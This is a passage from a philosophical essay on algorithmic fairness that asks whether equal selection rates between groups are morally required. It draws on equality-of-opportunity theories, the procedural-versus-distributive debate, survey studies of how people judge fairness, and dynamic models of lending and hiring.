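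The derivation also assumes that a favourable decision is worth the same in both groups. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* points out that an interview may be worth more to an unemployed applicant, and that unemployment may be more common in one group. The consequences depend on how one measures benefit. Suppose that an employer has 90 jobs for two groups of 100 applicants, and that a job is worth 1 to people in group a and 2 to people in group b. Equalising the groups' total gains would give 60 jobs to group a and 30 to group b, so the group that needs jobs more would get fewer. If we instead measure the position people end up in, everyone with a job is at 1, while people without one are at 0 in group a and −1 in group b. Equalising the groups' average positions would give about 27 jobs to group a and 63 to group b. Neither measure supports equal selection rates, and choosing between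 the measures is a moral decision.

### Equality of opportunity

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) uses theories of equality of opportunity to derive independence. It starts from what people deserve, whereas Baumann and colleagues consider what people receive.

Not every such theory supports equal rates. A libertarian would let an employer use any information it likes, including race. Formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", requires only that employers judge all applicants by relevant qualifications. If prejudice keeps women out of higher education, an employer that requires the same degree from men and women still meets this requirement. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have a fair chance to acquire the qualifications, and Heidari and colleagues use two versions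 of it.

Both versions separate features that society may hold people accountable for from features that it may not, such as race or family wealth. Features of the first kind determine the benefit a person deserves. A person's advantage is the benefit they receive minus the benefit they deserve. In the version named after Rawls, people who deserve the same benefit must have the same chance of each level of advantage, whatever their group.

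Suppose that everyone deserves a benefit of 1, and that an offer is worth 1 and a rejection 0. A person's advantage, the benefit they receive minus the benefit they deserve, is then 0 if they are hired and −1 if they are rejected, so the groups have the same chances of each only if their selection rates are equal. If qualified applicants deserve 1 and unqualified applicants 0, requiring equal chances leads to separation. Heidari and colleagues warn against relying on this second assumption without scrutiny, because outcomes reflect the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have affected.

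On their account, as in the benefit framework, independence is appropriate when no one deserves more than anyone else. But equal desert isn't sufficient. The benefit must also depend only on the decision, as their own medical illustration of independence shows. They imagine an invasive examination worth 1 to patients with a disease and −1 to everyone else, with the values reversed for avoiding it. All patients deserve the best result for them. Here the benefit depends on whether the decision is correct, so equal chances of benefit require equal accuracy in each group, not equal rates of examination.

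Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, state a more general principle, under which a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify inequality have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm depending on their morally arbitrary social traits. A separate theory of justice has to specify which features justify inequality. If no features justify inequality and the benefit depends only on the decision, the principle requires independence.

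The luck egalitarian version allows that circumstances may affect how much effort or qualification people show. It uses the economist John Roemer's proposal to compare people by their rank within their own group. Suppose in one group Alice has five years of education and Anna three, while in another Ben has seven and Bob five. If education is the accountable feature, the Rawlsian version requires equal prospects for Alice and Bob, who have the same number of years. Roemer's version requires equal prospects for Alice and Ben, who each rank first in their group, and may give Bob a worse position than Alice.

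Heidari and colleagues derive a form of sufficiency from this version by treating a person's predicted outcome as what the person deserves. But it leads to independence when applied directly to job offers. If applicants at every rank in group a have the same chance of an offer as those at the same rank in group b, averaging over the ranks gives the two groups equal selection rates. Hiring the best 45 of 100 applicants from each group is one such policy.

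On this view, the employer can tell the 15 qualified people it rejected from group a, who ranked 46th to 60th in their group, that it also rejected everyone with those ranks in group b. Roemer compares ranks because he regards the distribution of effort as a characteristic of the group, for which no individual member deserves credit or blame. But if the 15 owe their qualifications to their own choices, comparing ranks deprives them of something they earned. Rank within a group also doesn't show whether a person can do the job, so the argument is better suited to a place on a training course than to a post as a surgeon.

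## Is a gap in selection rates a matter of fairness or of distributive justice?

A critic can accept that equal selection rates are sometimes morally required and still deny that fairness is the reason. Groups may end up with unjust shares of jobs or loans even if every employer and bank treats each applicant fairly. On this view, independence measures something important about how jobs and loans are distributed, but not whether the decision procedure is fair.

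### Fair procedures and just distributions

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends this position. The argument runs as follows:

1. Procedural fairness concerns how a procedure treats the people who go through it. Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens end up spread across society.
2. A fair procedure treats equal cases equally. When a program makes statistical predictions, this means that people run the same risk of a wrong prediction whatever group they belong to.
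3. The right measure of that risk is how often a given prediction turns out to be wrong, because the decision-maker knows the prediction but not the outcome.
4. A procedure therefore treats people equally if its predictive values are the same for every group, which is the criterion of sufficiency.
5. Persons are the basic holders of moral claims, and any claims that groups have derive from those of persons.
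6. Once a procedure treats every individual fairly, there is no further unfairness to the group. A gap in selection rates can still be unjust, but as a matter of distribution.

Much of the argument depends on step 3. In hiring, the risk of a wrongful rejection could mean the false omission rate or the false negative rate. Hinsch prefers measures like the false omission rate because the false negative rate starts from who is qualified, which nobody knows at the time, and ignores the prediction, which the employer knows. If error rates then differ because base rates do, Hinsch regards this as a consequence of sound statistics. The employer that met sufficiency by hiring 67% of group a and 17% of group b therefore passes the test, although qualified applicants from group b were only half as likely to be hired as those from group a.

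Qualified applicants from group b might object that they know they are qualified. Hinsch discusses a similar case, in which an airport passenger knows there is no bomb in their bag. The passenger can calculate their own risk of a false alarm, and will usually get a different figure from the security staff, who don't know this. Hinsch replies that the staff can't have a general duty to ignore what they have reason to expect. That seems right, but it shows only that the staff may act on their own information. Qualified people in group b could still have a complaint about having half the chance of their counterparts in group a.

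Another objection to step 4 fails because Hinsch does not have to count as fair the lottery that hires 90% of one group and 10% of an equally qualified group. The lottery has equal predictive values, but Hinsch also requires a procedure to predict reasonably well, and a lottery predicts nothing. If base rates are equal and the predictions carry any information, equal predictive values guarantee equal selection rates, so Hinsch's test and independence conflict only where base rates differ.

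In steps 5 and 6, Hinsch follows the philosopher John Rawls, who described persons as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims". Hinsch calls group fairness a misconception because it implies that a group could be treated unfairly even when none of its members has been.

Hinsch thinks some gaps between groups matter. Few people would mind if more green-eyed than blue-eyed people took holidays in the mountains, but it matters that men hold a disproportionate share of senior management posts. Managers and political leaders make decisions that affect everyone, and their own interests influence those decisions. Hinsch concludes that people have a claim to a fair opportunity for their groups to advance their members' interests, and that this suggests a principle of proportional representation.

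Proportional representation is close to independence, but it compares the people selected with the whole population, while independence compares them with the applicants. If women are half the population but 30% of the applicants for senior posts, equal selection rates would give women 30% of the posts and proportional representation would give them 50%.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that neither independence nor equal predictive values are necessary for fairness. In Hedden's example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is biased and has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. A program uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict as well, and the program does not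 use information about the room.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
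| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria, the tenth of which is statistical parity. The program violates all of them except calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the ten it violates is necessary for fairness.

The objection about perfect accuracy applies only when base rates differ. In this example they are equal, and independence still fails. But the example also counts against Hinsch, because the predictive values differ between the rooms. Anyone who agrees with Hedden that the program is perfectly fair must reject the criterion on which Hinsch bases procedural fairness.

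Hedden is mainly concerned with predictions, not the decisions based on them, but suggests that attaching payoffs to the predictions would make no difference. If everyone predicted to get heads wins a prize, then 60% of room A and 50% of room B win, and it is hard to see who could complain. The random assignment seems to explain why, since each of the 40 people had the same 55% chance of a prize before anyone received a coin or a room, and nobody's room affected which coin they got.

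Race and gender differ from the groups in the coin example because, as Hedden acknowledges, they affect people's features and behaviour and have been grounds for oppression. Defenders of independence can therefore require equal selection rates only for groups that influence people's prospects in this way. They don't need to claim that rates must be equal for every possible division of people into groups, which the coin example shows to be false.

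### The reply that people are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, point to another difference. Someone can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times. The developers of COMPAS used data on thousands of other defendants instead. An insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own record, or from the accidents of people of a similar age and gender. With the second method, careful drivers may pay more because of how other people drive.

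Viganò and colleagues argue that predicting a person's behaviour from other people's data is morally questionable because it fails to treat the person as an individual. Other reasons can outweigh this objection. In an emergency, for instance, a doctor may rely on statistics about a patient's race if that makes the patient more likely to survive. But if group data raise the chance of preventing some serious wrong from 60% to 80%, they think this benefit might make the predictions fair only if the harm from mistakes is also proportionate across groups. A statistical criterion such as equalized odds could then be necessary for predictions of this kind, even though it isn't necessary for predictions about coins.

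This reply keeps the question open, but it gives little support to independence in particular. Viganò and colleagues don't say which criterion is necessary, and their example concerns the harm done by mistakes, which separation measures more directly. An employer that equalizes selection rates also continues to judge applicants by data about other people. Some philosophers doubt the underlying principle too. Frederick Schauer objects that even evidence about one individual relies on generalizations, and Viganò and colleagues answer that a generalization from someone's own past doesn't treat them as a member of a class.

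This reply doesn't fully answer a second version of Hedden's argument, which replaces the coins with any real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and uses a perfectly calibrated program. People again go to the two rooms at random. The program could well have learned from other people's data, and it can violate the same ten criteria, yet it doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room. The argument therefore seems to depend more on the random rooms than on the coins, and the better reply to Hedden is that rooms are not social groups.

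### Should differences in scores match differences in base rates?

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defends a criterion that opposes independence more directly. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

average score(a) − average score(b) = p(a) − p(b)

Eva divides this into two requirements. The gap in scores must be no larger than the gap in base rates, so that similar groups get similar scores, and no smaller, so that different groups get different scores. To support the second requirement, Eva imagines a program that predicts similar reoffending rates for women and men, even though women reoffend much less often. This would be "manifestly unfair" to women.

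In the hiring example, the base rates are 60% and 30%, so base rate tracking requires the groups' average scores to differ by 30 percentage points. If an offer counts as a score of 1 and a rejection as 0, a group's average score is its selection rate. The perfect predictor then satisfies base rate tracking. The gap is too small under the equal-rate rule (0 points) and the equal-error rule (18 points), and too large under the rule that hires 67% of group a and 17% of group b (50 points).

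*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. Calibrated scores always have the right gap between groups, but miscalibrated scores can have it too. If the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, average scores of 0.7 and 0.4 have the required difference of 0.3 even though they overstate both groups' qualifications. Eva also mentions a version that compares ratios, which these scores would fail because 0.7 is only 1.75 times 0.4, while one base rate is twice the other.

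The example about women is convincing because a risk score is a claim about what someone will do, and the program's claims about women are false, whereas a job offer is not such a claim. An employer could give applicants accurate scores that satisfy base rate tracking, then use different cut-offs to hire the best 45 from each group, so that the offers satisfy independence. The two criteria conflict only if both apply to the scores or both apply to the offers. Eva thinks that most of the discussion carries over from scores to yes-or-no predictions, but extending it to decisions requires a further argument that groups with different base rates ought to receive different shares of the good.

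### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Part of the disagreement with Hinsch is about words. Hinsch notes that people often use "fairness" and "justice" interchangeably, but uses "fairness" only for procedures and "justice" only for outcomes. A defender of independence who uses "fairness" for both might say that the hypothetical town with unequal selection rates is less fair than the other, while Hinsch could call it less just. They might then agree about what is wrong there, and Räz's claim that independence has a distinctive role would still hold as a claim about distributive justice.

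A defender can also reply that a decision system is an institution as well as a predictor. An employer decides how many people to hire and where to set the cut-off, and it distributes something that people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats the use of algorithms to allocate benefits and burdens as a separate category. Hedden accepts that an institution can be unfair even if the predictor it uses is fair, and mentions different risk thresholds for different groups as one possible response.

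Hinsch's account of discrimination gives this reply some support. Hinsch says that if only one employer preferred men, it would treat women unfairly but would not discriminate against them, because they could easily find work elsewhere. On this account, discrimination comes from the cumulative effect of many such decisions. If cumulative effects matter, checking the predictive values of one program at a time isn't enough to rule out discrimination, and someone also has to look at how jobs are distributed.

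Independence is compatible with the point that only persons have basic claims. In the rescue drone case, the claims belonged to individuals, and the group's rescue rate was only evidence of their chances. The account that compares average benefits can also treat a group's average as a summary of its members' prospects.

Selection rates are less direct evidence in hiring, however. If an employer with a perfect predictor hires 30% of group b, qualified applicants are certain of an offer and the others have no chance. The 30% figure describes the prospects of someone about whom we know only their group, such as a child born into group b who will one day apply. If nothing changes, that child has worse prospects than a child in group a, and can complain of this as an individual. But the complaint is about schools, incomes and many employers together, and isn't obviously one against the particular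 employer that later turns the child down.

### Who should correct a gap?

The two views therefore still disagree about who is responsible for correcting a gap. If a gap shows that an employer's procedure is unfair, the employer has to change the procedure. If the procedure is fair but the distribution is unjust, it may be better for someone else to act. Hedden suggests reparations, criminal justice reform and changes to the tax code. Hinsch thinks that fair procedures would noticeably reduce the pay gap between men and women, because much of it comes from discrimination. But markets would produce large inequalities of income even if every transaction were fair, and correcting those requires redistribution.

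The answer matters to the 15 qualified people from group a who miss out under equal rates. If society as a whole is responsible for the gap, taxpayers could share the cost of correcting it instead. This argument is strong when the gap is in income, because money can make up for it, but weaker when money can't replace the good being distributed. Taxes can pay for better schools, but only those who appoint managers can give women a share in running companies today.

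Calling a gap a matter of distributive justice also doesn't free employers from responsibility. Hinsch holds that distributive justice requires the burdens a selection procedure imposes on individuals to be proportionate and to fit into a just distribution across society. For example, a low credit rating based on frequent moves may do far more damage to a person with little income and education than to a well-paid professional. Hinsch thinks philosophy can't determine exactly how large a burden is acceptable, and leaves this to common sense and a fair political process. An employer could therefore have a duty to reduce a gap that its own procedure did not unfairly create, but someone would have to show why the duty falls on that employer.

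### Which criterion do people's judgments match?

If the dispute is partly about the meaning of "fairness", it helps to know how people outside the field judge such cases. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One hundred people judged predictions of crime and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten people, their actual outcomes and the predictions of two algorithms, and participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. A program selected up to 20 questions for each participant to find out which of four criteria best matched their choices: independence, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong).

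Independence matched the responses of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other criterion matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants did not clearly fit any of the four. Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. When they tried an interface that displayed the gap under each criterion, independence matched 17 of 20 participants for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

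These results have important limits. The two algorithms in each question were equally accurate, so participants never had to give up accuracy to get equal rates. When they had to choose between accuracy and equality in a separate survey, they gave accuracy more weight if the stakes were high. Also, 74% of the participants described themselves as liberal, compared with 33% of the American population.

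Independence may also have done well because it is easy to see, since comparing selection rates doesn't require looking at actual outcomes. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) chose it for the first of the two surveys in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* because they considered it the simplest definition.

Later studies found less support for independence. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring, an employee award and a school art prize. They explained four criteria and analysed only the 1,533 participants who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly. Independence was not the most popular choice in any country. Equalized odds came first in China, equal opportunity in Japan and the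 United States, and equal numbers from each group in France. The French result is hard to interpret because equal numbers was the first option on the list and the easiest to understand.

*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) summarises two other studies. In one, about bail, a slim majority of participants preferred equal false positive rates, while a substantial minority preferred equal accuracy or independence. In the other, about choosing candidates for interview, participants rated systems that met equal opportunity or equalized odds as fairer than those that met independence.

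Kandul and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own with 109 people in Zurich, all with a background in science or technology. An imaginary employment agency gave places on a job-coaching programme to 88% of white and 67% of black job seekers. Participants chose the best criterion for judging this. About half of them first had to say who benefits from coaching and whether people who won't find a job deserve it equally. The counts were:

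| Criterion | No guidance (54 people) | Questions about benefit and desert (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Independence | 14 | 8 |
| Equal share of each group coached and then employed | 4 | 10 |

The questions changed people's choices, but the result doesn't show that reflection leads people to favour equal opportunity. In the guided version, three of the six combinations of answers led to that criterion, and one led to each of the others. Random answers would have produced about 28 choices of equal opportunity and 9 of independence, and the actual choices did not differ significantly from this pattern.

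Other studies suggest that people's judgments depend on why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them familiar with machine learning, to rate systems for detecting cancer. When participants had no information about differences between two racial groups, they preferred systems that were equally accurate for both. When they learned that models trained separately on each group differed in accuracy by 10 percentage points, they tended to rate a system that kept this difference as fairer. The experiment compared accuracy rather than selection rates, so it bears only indirectly on independence. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, a survey with 51 responses found broad support for equal error rates but divided views on independence when base rates differ. Participants in *EARN Fairness* (2024) ranked conditional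 statistical parity among their top criteria, which suggests that some people want equal selection rates only among applicants who are alike in a relevant way.

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that studies of this kind rely on people being good judges of what is fair. Surveys can show which rules people would accept, and the 2019 results suggest that many people call unequal rates discriminatory without first asking if the procedure was accurate, so Hinsch's narrow use of "fairness" may not be the ordinary one. But a majority can be wrong about what justice requires, and none of these studies asked participants to explain their choice to a qualified applicant who would lose a job because of it.

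## Do equal selection rates help the disadvantaged group over time?

So far, we have assumed that each group's qualifications are fixed. But people gain experience from a job, and a loan can pay for a business or a course, so today's decisions may affect who is qualified tomorrow. An employer that hires accurately may then preserve or even widen a gap in qualifications, because the better qualified group gets more jobs, gains more experience and applies with better qualifications next time. If equal selection rates broke this cycle, the employer could give the qualified applicants it passes over another reason for its decision, which is that the rule would eventually make such decisions unnecessary.

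*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) points out that research on algorithmic fairness usually takes qualifications as given, while many economists treat them as investments that people make in response to employers' decisions. Models in which qualifications change differ on whether equal selection rates help, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how a favourable decision affects people.

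### When accurate selection widens a gap

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, imagine an institution that offers a limited number of places, n, again and again. Each round has four steps:

1. Every applicant gets a random score from an exponential distribution, in which most scores are low and a few are very high. The two groups' distributions differ only in their means, μ(a) and μ(b).
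2. The n people with the highest scores are the ones who would succeed. The institution knows the scores and sets a cut-off θ that exactly n people reach, so it makes no mistakes.
3. A group's selection rate is the share of its members above the cut-off, e^(−θ/μ), which is larger for the group with the higher mean.
4. Each group's mean then changes according to the rule: new μ = (1 − α) × μ + β × selection rate.

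Each round, a group loses a fraction α of its mean (the loss rate), and β measures how much it gains from favourable decisions. In lending, for example, people spend money on living costs, but loans add to their group's resources. In bail decisions, the loss might come from jailing people, which can cut social ties and reduce trust in the state.

Suppose group a has 200 members, group b has 100, and there are 50 places, with α = 0.5 and β = 5. A group's mean μ stops changing when its loss equals its gain, which happens when μ = (β ÷ α) × selection rate, or 10 times the selection rate. If group a gets all 50 places, its selection rate is 25% and its mean settles at 2.5. Group b's mean falls to 0 and never recovers, because none of its members reach the cut-off. Paaßen and colleagues show that this outcome is stable and that, in this example, even a slight initial lead for group a produces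 it.

Under independence, both groups have a selection rate of 50 ÷ 300, or one sixth, so both means settle at 5/3. The top sixths of the two groups then together make up the top sixth of the whole population, so equal rates no longer conflict with accuracy.

The following figures come from applying these rules to groups that start with means of 1.50 and 1.75:

| Rounds completed | Means under accurate selection (b, a) | Selection rates under accurate selection (b, a) | Means under equal rates (b, a) |
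|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50, 1.75 | 13.7%, 18.2% | 1.50, 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.34, 1.83 | 10.8%, 19.6% | 1.63, 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.03, 1.98 | 5.5%, 22.2% | 1.66, 1.67 |
| 6 | 0.51, 2.25 | 0.2%, 24.9% | 1.66, 1.67 |

Accurate selection meets separation and sufficiency in every round, yet by the end it selects almost no one from group b. Equal selection rates halve the gap each round, and in the first round they move only three of the 50 places from group a to group b. The one-time loss of accuracy is therefore small compared with the later difference between the groups.

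Paaßen and colleagues warn that their model is "not necessarily realistic" and use it to show that such a vicious circle can exist, not that it is common. The circle also depends on places being scarce. The formulas imply that a small gap grows only if fewer than about 37% of applicants get a place. With 150 places instead of 50, a small gap would shrink without any fairness rule, although a large one could still leave group b with nothing.

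Equal rates don't increase the total benefit in this model either. Everyone's scores add up to 500 in both final states, because the 50 places bring the same gain whoever gets them. Independence only spreads the gain more evenly, and group a ends up with a mean score of 1.67 instead of 2.5.

The most important assumption, in step 4, is that a place helps a group even if the person who gets it fails. The three extra people selected from group b in the first round are not among the top 50, so they fail. If only successful people raised their group's mean, group b would gain nothing from the extra places. Its mean would fall to 1.43, as it does under accurate selection, and the gap would grow from 0.25 to 0.27 even with equal selection rates.

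### When a favourable decision does harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study lending, where a failed selection can leave a person worse off. Borrowers who repay gain credit score, borrowers who default lose it, and people who don't get a loan stay where they are. If a person repays with probability ρ, gains c₁ points by repaying and loses c₀ points by defaulting, then

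expected change in score = c₁ × ρ − c₀ × (1 − ρ)

In the simulation, repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points (c₁) and defaulting lowers it by 150 (c₀), so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

If a lender starts with the safest borrowers in a group, the group's mean score rises. As it lends to riskier people, the gain levels off, shrinks and finally turns into a loss. The harm threshold is the lending rate at which the gain has shrunk to zero. Equal lending rates lower the disadvantaged group's mean score if the common rate is above that group's threshold. A lender that only maximises profit never lends above this threshold if it needs a higher chance of repayment to make money than the borrower needs to gain from the loan. Liu and colleagues consider this condition plausible because a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower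 defaults but earns only interest when the borrower repays.

Equal lending rates can harm the disadvantaged group if they are set too high, as a small example shows. In group b, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 70% chance and 60% have a 50% chance. In group a, 80% have a 90% chance and 20% have a 50% chance. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. Without a fairness rule, it lends to 80% of group a and 20% of group b, and group b's mean credit score rises by 10.5 points. That score would rise most if the bank lent to 40% of group b, and would fall if it lent to more than 72%.

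If the bank has to lend to both groups at the same rate, the most profitable rate depends on the size of the groups:

| Group b's share of the population | Common lending rate | Change in group b's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 80% | −3.0 |
| 40% | 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 20% | +10.5 |

When group b is small, the bank makes some bad loans there rather than give up many good loans in group a. When group b is large, the bank cuts lending to group a instead, and group b gains nothing from the rule. Liu and colleagues generalize the first case, proving that equal rates cause harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the other group's most profitable rate would lower its mean score.

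Equal opportunity, which equalises lending rates among people who would repay, can also cause harm. In the first row of the table, it would lead the bank to lend to about 85% of group b, lowering the group's mean by almost five points. In other cases, equal opportunity avoids harm that equal lending rates cause. It can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a rule. Independence never does this if the bank would otherwise lend to that group at a lower rate than to the other group. Neither criterion is always better for the disadvantaged group.

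The simulation used the same 2003 credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, for a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the mean score of black people, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it.

The repayment rates in this simulation come from real records, but the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions. The records also count defaults on any account, which are much more common than defaults on a new loan, so the simulation probably exaggerates the danger of lending more. Even so, it shows that the danger is not just theoretical.

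Equal selection rates are more likely to help the disadvantaged group when there is measurement bias. If a bank underestimates how many people in the group would repay, it lends to too few of them, and raising the group's selection rate can correct this. Liu and colleagues conclude that such errors should count in favour of fairness criteria.

### Raising one group or lowering the other

Whether an institution equalises rates by levelling up or levelling down matters even more if qualifications respond to the choice. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, follow the share of qualified people in each group, p, over many rounds:

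new p = p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₀

Here f₁ is the fraction of potentially qualified people who turn out to be qualified, and f₀ is the fraction of potentially unqualified people who turn out to be qualified. Both depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution selected from the group in the previous round. Mouzannar and colleagues do not assume a specific form for this dependence, so their results cover many kinds of feedback.

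They put no limit on the number of places. In the running hiring example, with base rates of 60% and 30%, they call hiring 30% of each group under-acceptance and hiring 60% of each over-acceptance. With groups of equal size, a profit-maximising employer chooses over-acceptance if a qualified employee brings in more than an unqualified one costs.

Suppose that the share of qualified people in a group moves towards 60% when its selection rate is above 40%, and towards 30% when the rate is lower. If employers hire exactly the qualified people, group a stays at 60% qualified and group b at 30%. The groups become equal at 30% if employers hire so few qualified people from group a that its selection rate falls below 40% (under-acceptance). They become equal at 60% if employers hire enough unqualified people from group b to raise its rate above 40% (over-acceptance).

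This pattern is fairly general. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that if staying qualified is at least as easy as becoming qualified, under-acceptance leads to equality from almost any starting point. The resulting population is never better qualified than it would have been under accurate selection, and it may be less qualified. Over-acceptance may not lead to equality, but when it does, the population is at least as well qualified as it would have been under accurate selection.

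Selecting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group can fail to help the group if it leaves fewer members qualified later. Some critics of affirmative action in universities claim that this happens, a view known as the mismatch hypothesis. Mouzannar and colleagues argue that either side could be right, depending on whether the groups become equal.

Equal selection rates can also be counterproductive when accurate selection would have closed the gap anyway. Over-acceptance may then keep group b permanently behind, and an institution may not know in advance whether this is the case. But if the gap would have closed slowly and over-acceptance closes it faster, the institution itself can gain in the long run, because it soon has more qualified people to choose from.

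### When people decide whether to acquire skills

Equal rates may also change how much people gain by becoming qualified. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), Coate and Loury consider employers who don't know which workers are qualified and use a test to decide whom to assign to a better job. Becoming qualified is harder for some workers than for others, but the difficulty is distributed the same way in both groups. If employers expect few members of group b to be qualified, they require better test results from that group. Its members then gain less by becoming qualified, so fewer of them do, and the employers' expectation comes true.

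A rule requiring equal assignment rates might end this stereotype or make it worse. Suppose workers can pass the test, fail it or get an unclear result. Qualified workers pass 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30% of the time. Unqualified workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20% of the time. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of workers who qualify is then 0.7 times the amount by which qualifying raises their chance of getting the better job.

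| Whom employers assign to the better job | Chance if qualified | Chance if unqualified | Share who qualify | Share who get the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a: passes and unclear results | 100% | 20% | 56% | 65% |
| Group b before the rule: passes only | 70% | 0% | 49% | 34% |
| Group b under the rule: passes, unclear results and 21% of fails | 100% | 37% | 44% | 65% |

In this example, group b makes up 5% of workers, and an unqualified worker in the better job costs an employer one and a half times what a qualified one brings in. Employers therefore find it cheaper to promote some members of group b who failed than to hold back members of group a with unclear results. Nearly twice as many members of group b get the better job, but fewer members of the group become qualified because they have a good chance of getting the job anyway. The employers' low opinion of the group is then more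 justified than before. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising, and it is the only stable one under these conditions.

They also identify conditions under which equal rates always remove the stereotype. Roughly, this happens if the test reveals little about who is qualified, or if becoming qualified is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They divide the labour market into temporary jobs, which workers enter first, and permanent jobs, where employers consider each worker's past performance. They apply the rule of equal rates only to entry into temporary jobs. When more members of a group do well at work, the group's reputation improves, and its next generation can invest in education more easily.

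Hu and Chen prove that this process has one stable outcome, in which both groups do equally well. As the process approaches that outcome, the rule constrains employers less and less, until they would hire at equal rates without it. If employers want more skilled workers than they can find, the disadvantaged group ends up better off than under group-blind hiring, and the other group ends up no worse off.

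The two models differ partly because of what employers can observe. In Hu and Chen's model, employers see how much each applicant has invested and set a minimum for each group, so nobody gets a skilled job without investing. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see only a test result, so someone who hasn't invested can benefit from the lower standard. The groups in Hu and Chen's model would also stop converging if a better reputation didn't make education cheaper for others in the group. Hu and Chen assume that both groups have the same distribution of ability, which is why equal entry rates bring in equally able workers.

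### A goal or a temporary remedy?

Once two groups are equally qualified, accurate selection produces equal rates without a rule requiring them. The models therefore support independence mainly as a temporary way to make the groups equally qualified. They give no reason to keep enforcing equal rates if the groups' qualifications still differ and the rule does nothing to change that.

Ending the rule is safe only if equality is stable without it. Equality is stable in Hu and Chen's model, but not in the example from Paaßen and colleagues, because places there are scarce. Six rounds of equal rates reduce the gap between the means to 0.004, but once accurate selection resumes, the gap grows by about 40% a round and returns to its original size after about 12 rounds. In the patronising outcome described by Coate and Loury, employers go back to demanding a pass from group b as soon as the rule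 ends, so the group keeps its gains only if the rule is permanent.

A laboratory experiment with people gives some reason to doubt that employers and workers will keep the habits they form under a temporary measure after it ends. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) had participants act as firms and workers, and created conditions in which firms discriminated against one group. Paying firms a subsidy to hire workers from that group almost eliminated the discrimination, whatever the subsidy's size and duration, but few of the benefits remained after it ended. The experiment tested subsidies rather than a requirement of equal selection rates, and a laboratory game can't reproduce changes in schools or families over a generation.

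Gaps can also close without a rule of equal rates. Mouzannar and colleagues cite American census figures showing that 13% of men and 8% of women over 25 had a university degree in 1967, compared with 32% of men and 33% of women in 2015. They mention two reported reasons for the change, a 1972 law against discrimination in education and the removal of quotas. These measures removed barriers instead of equalising admission rates, and the change took almost half a century.

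Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could pursue improvement more directly by choosing the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. In the lending example, the bank would continue lending to 80% of group a and, if the limit allowed, would lend to 40% of group b, whatever that group's size. But it would need a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers, whereas it can equalise lending rates without one.

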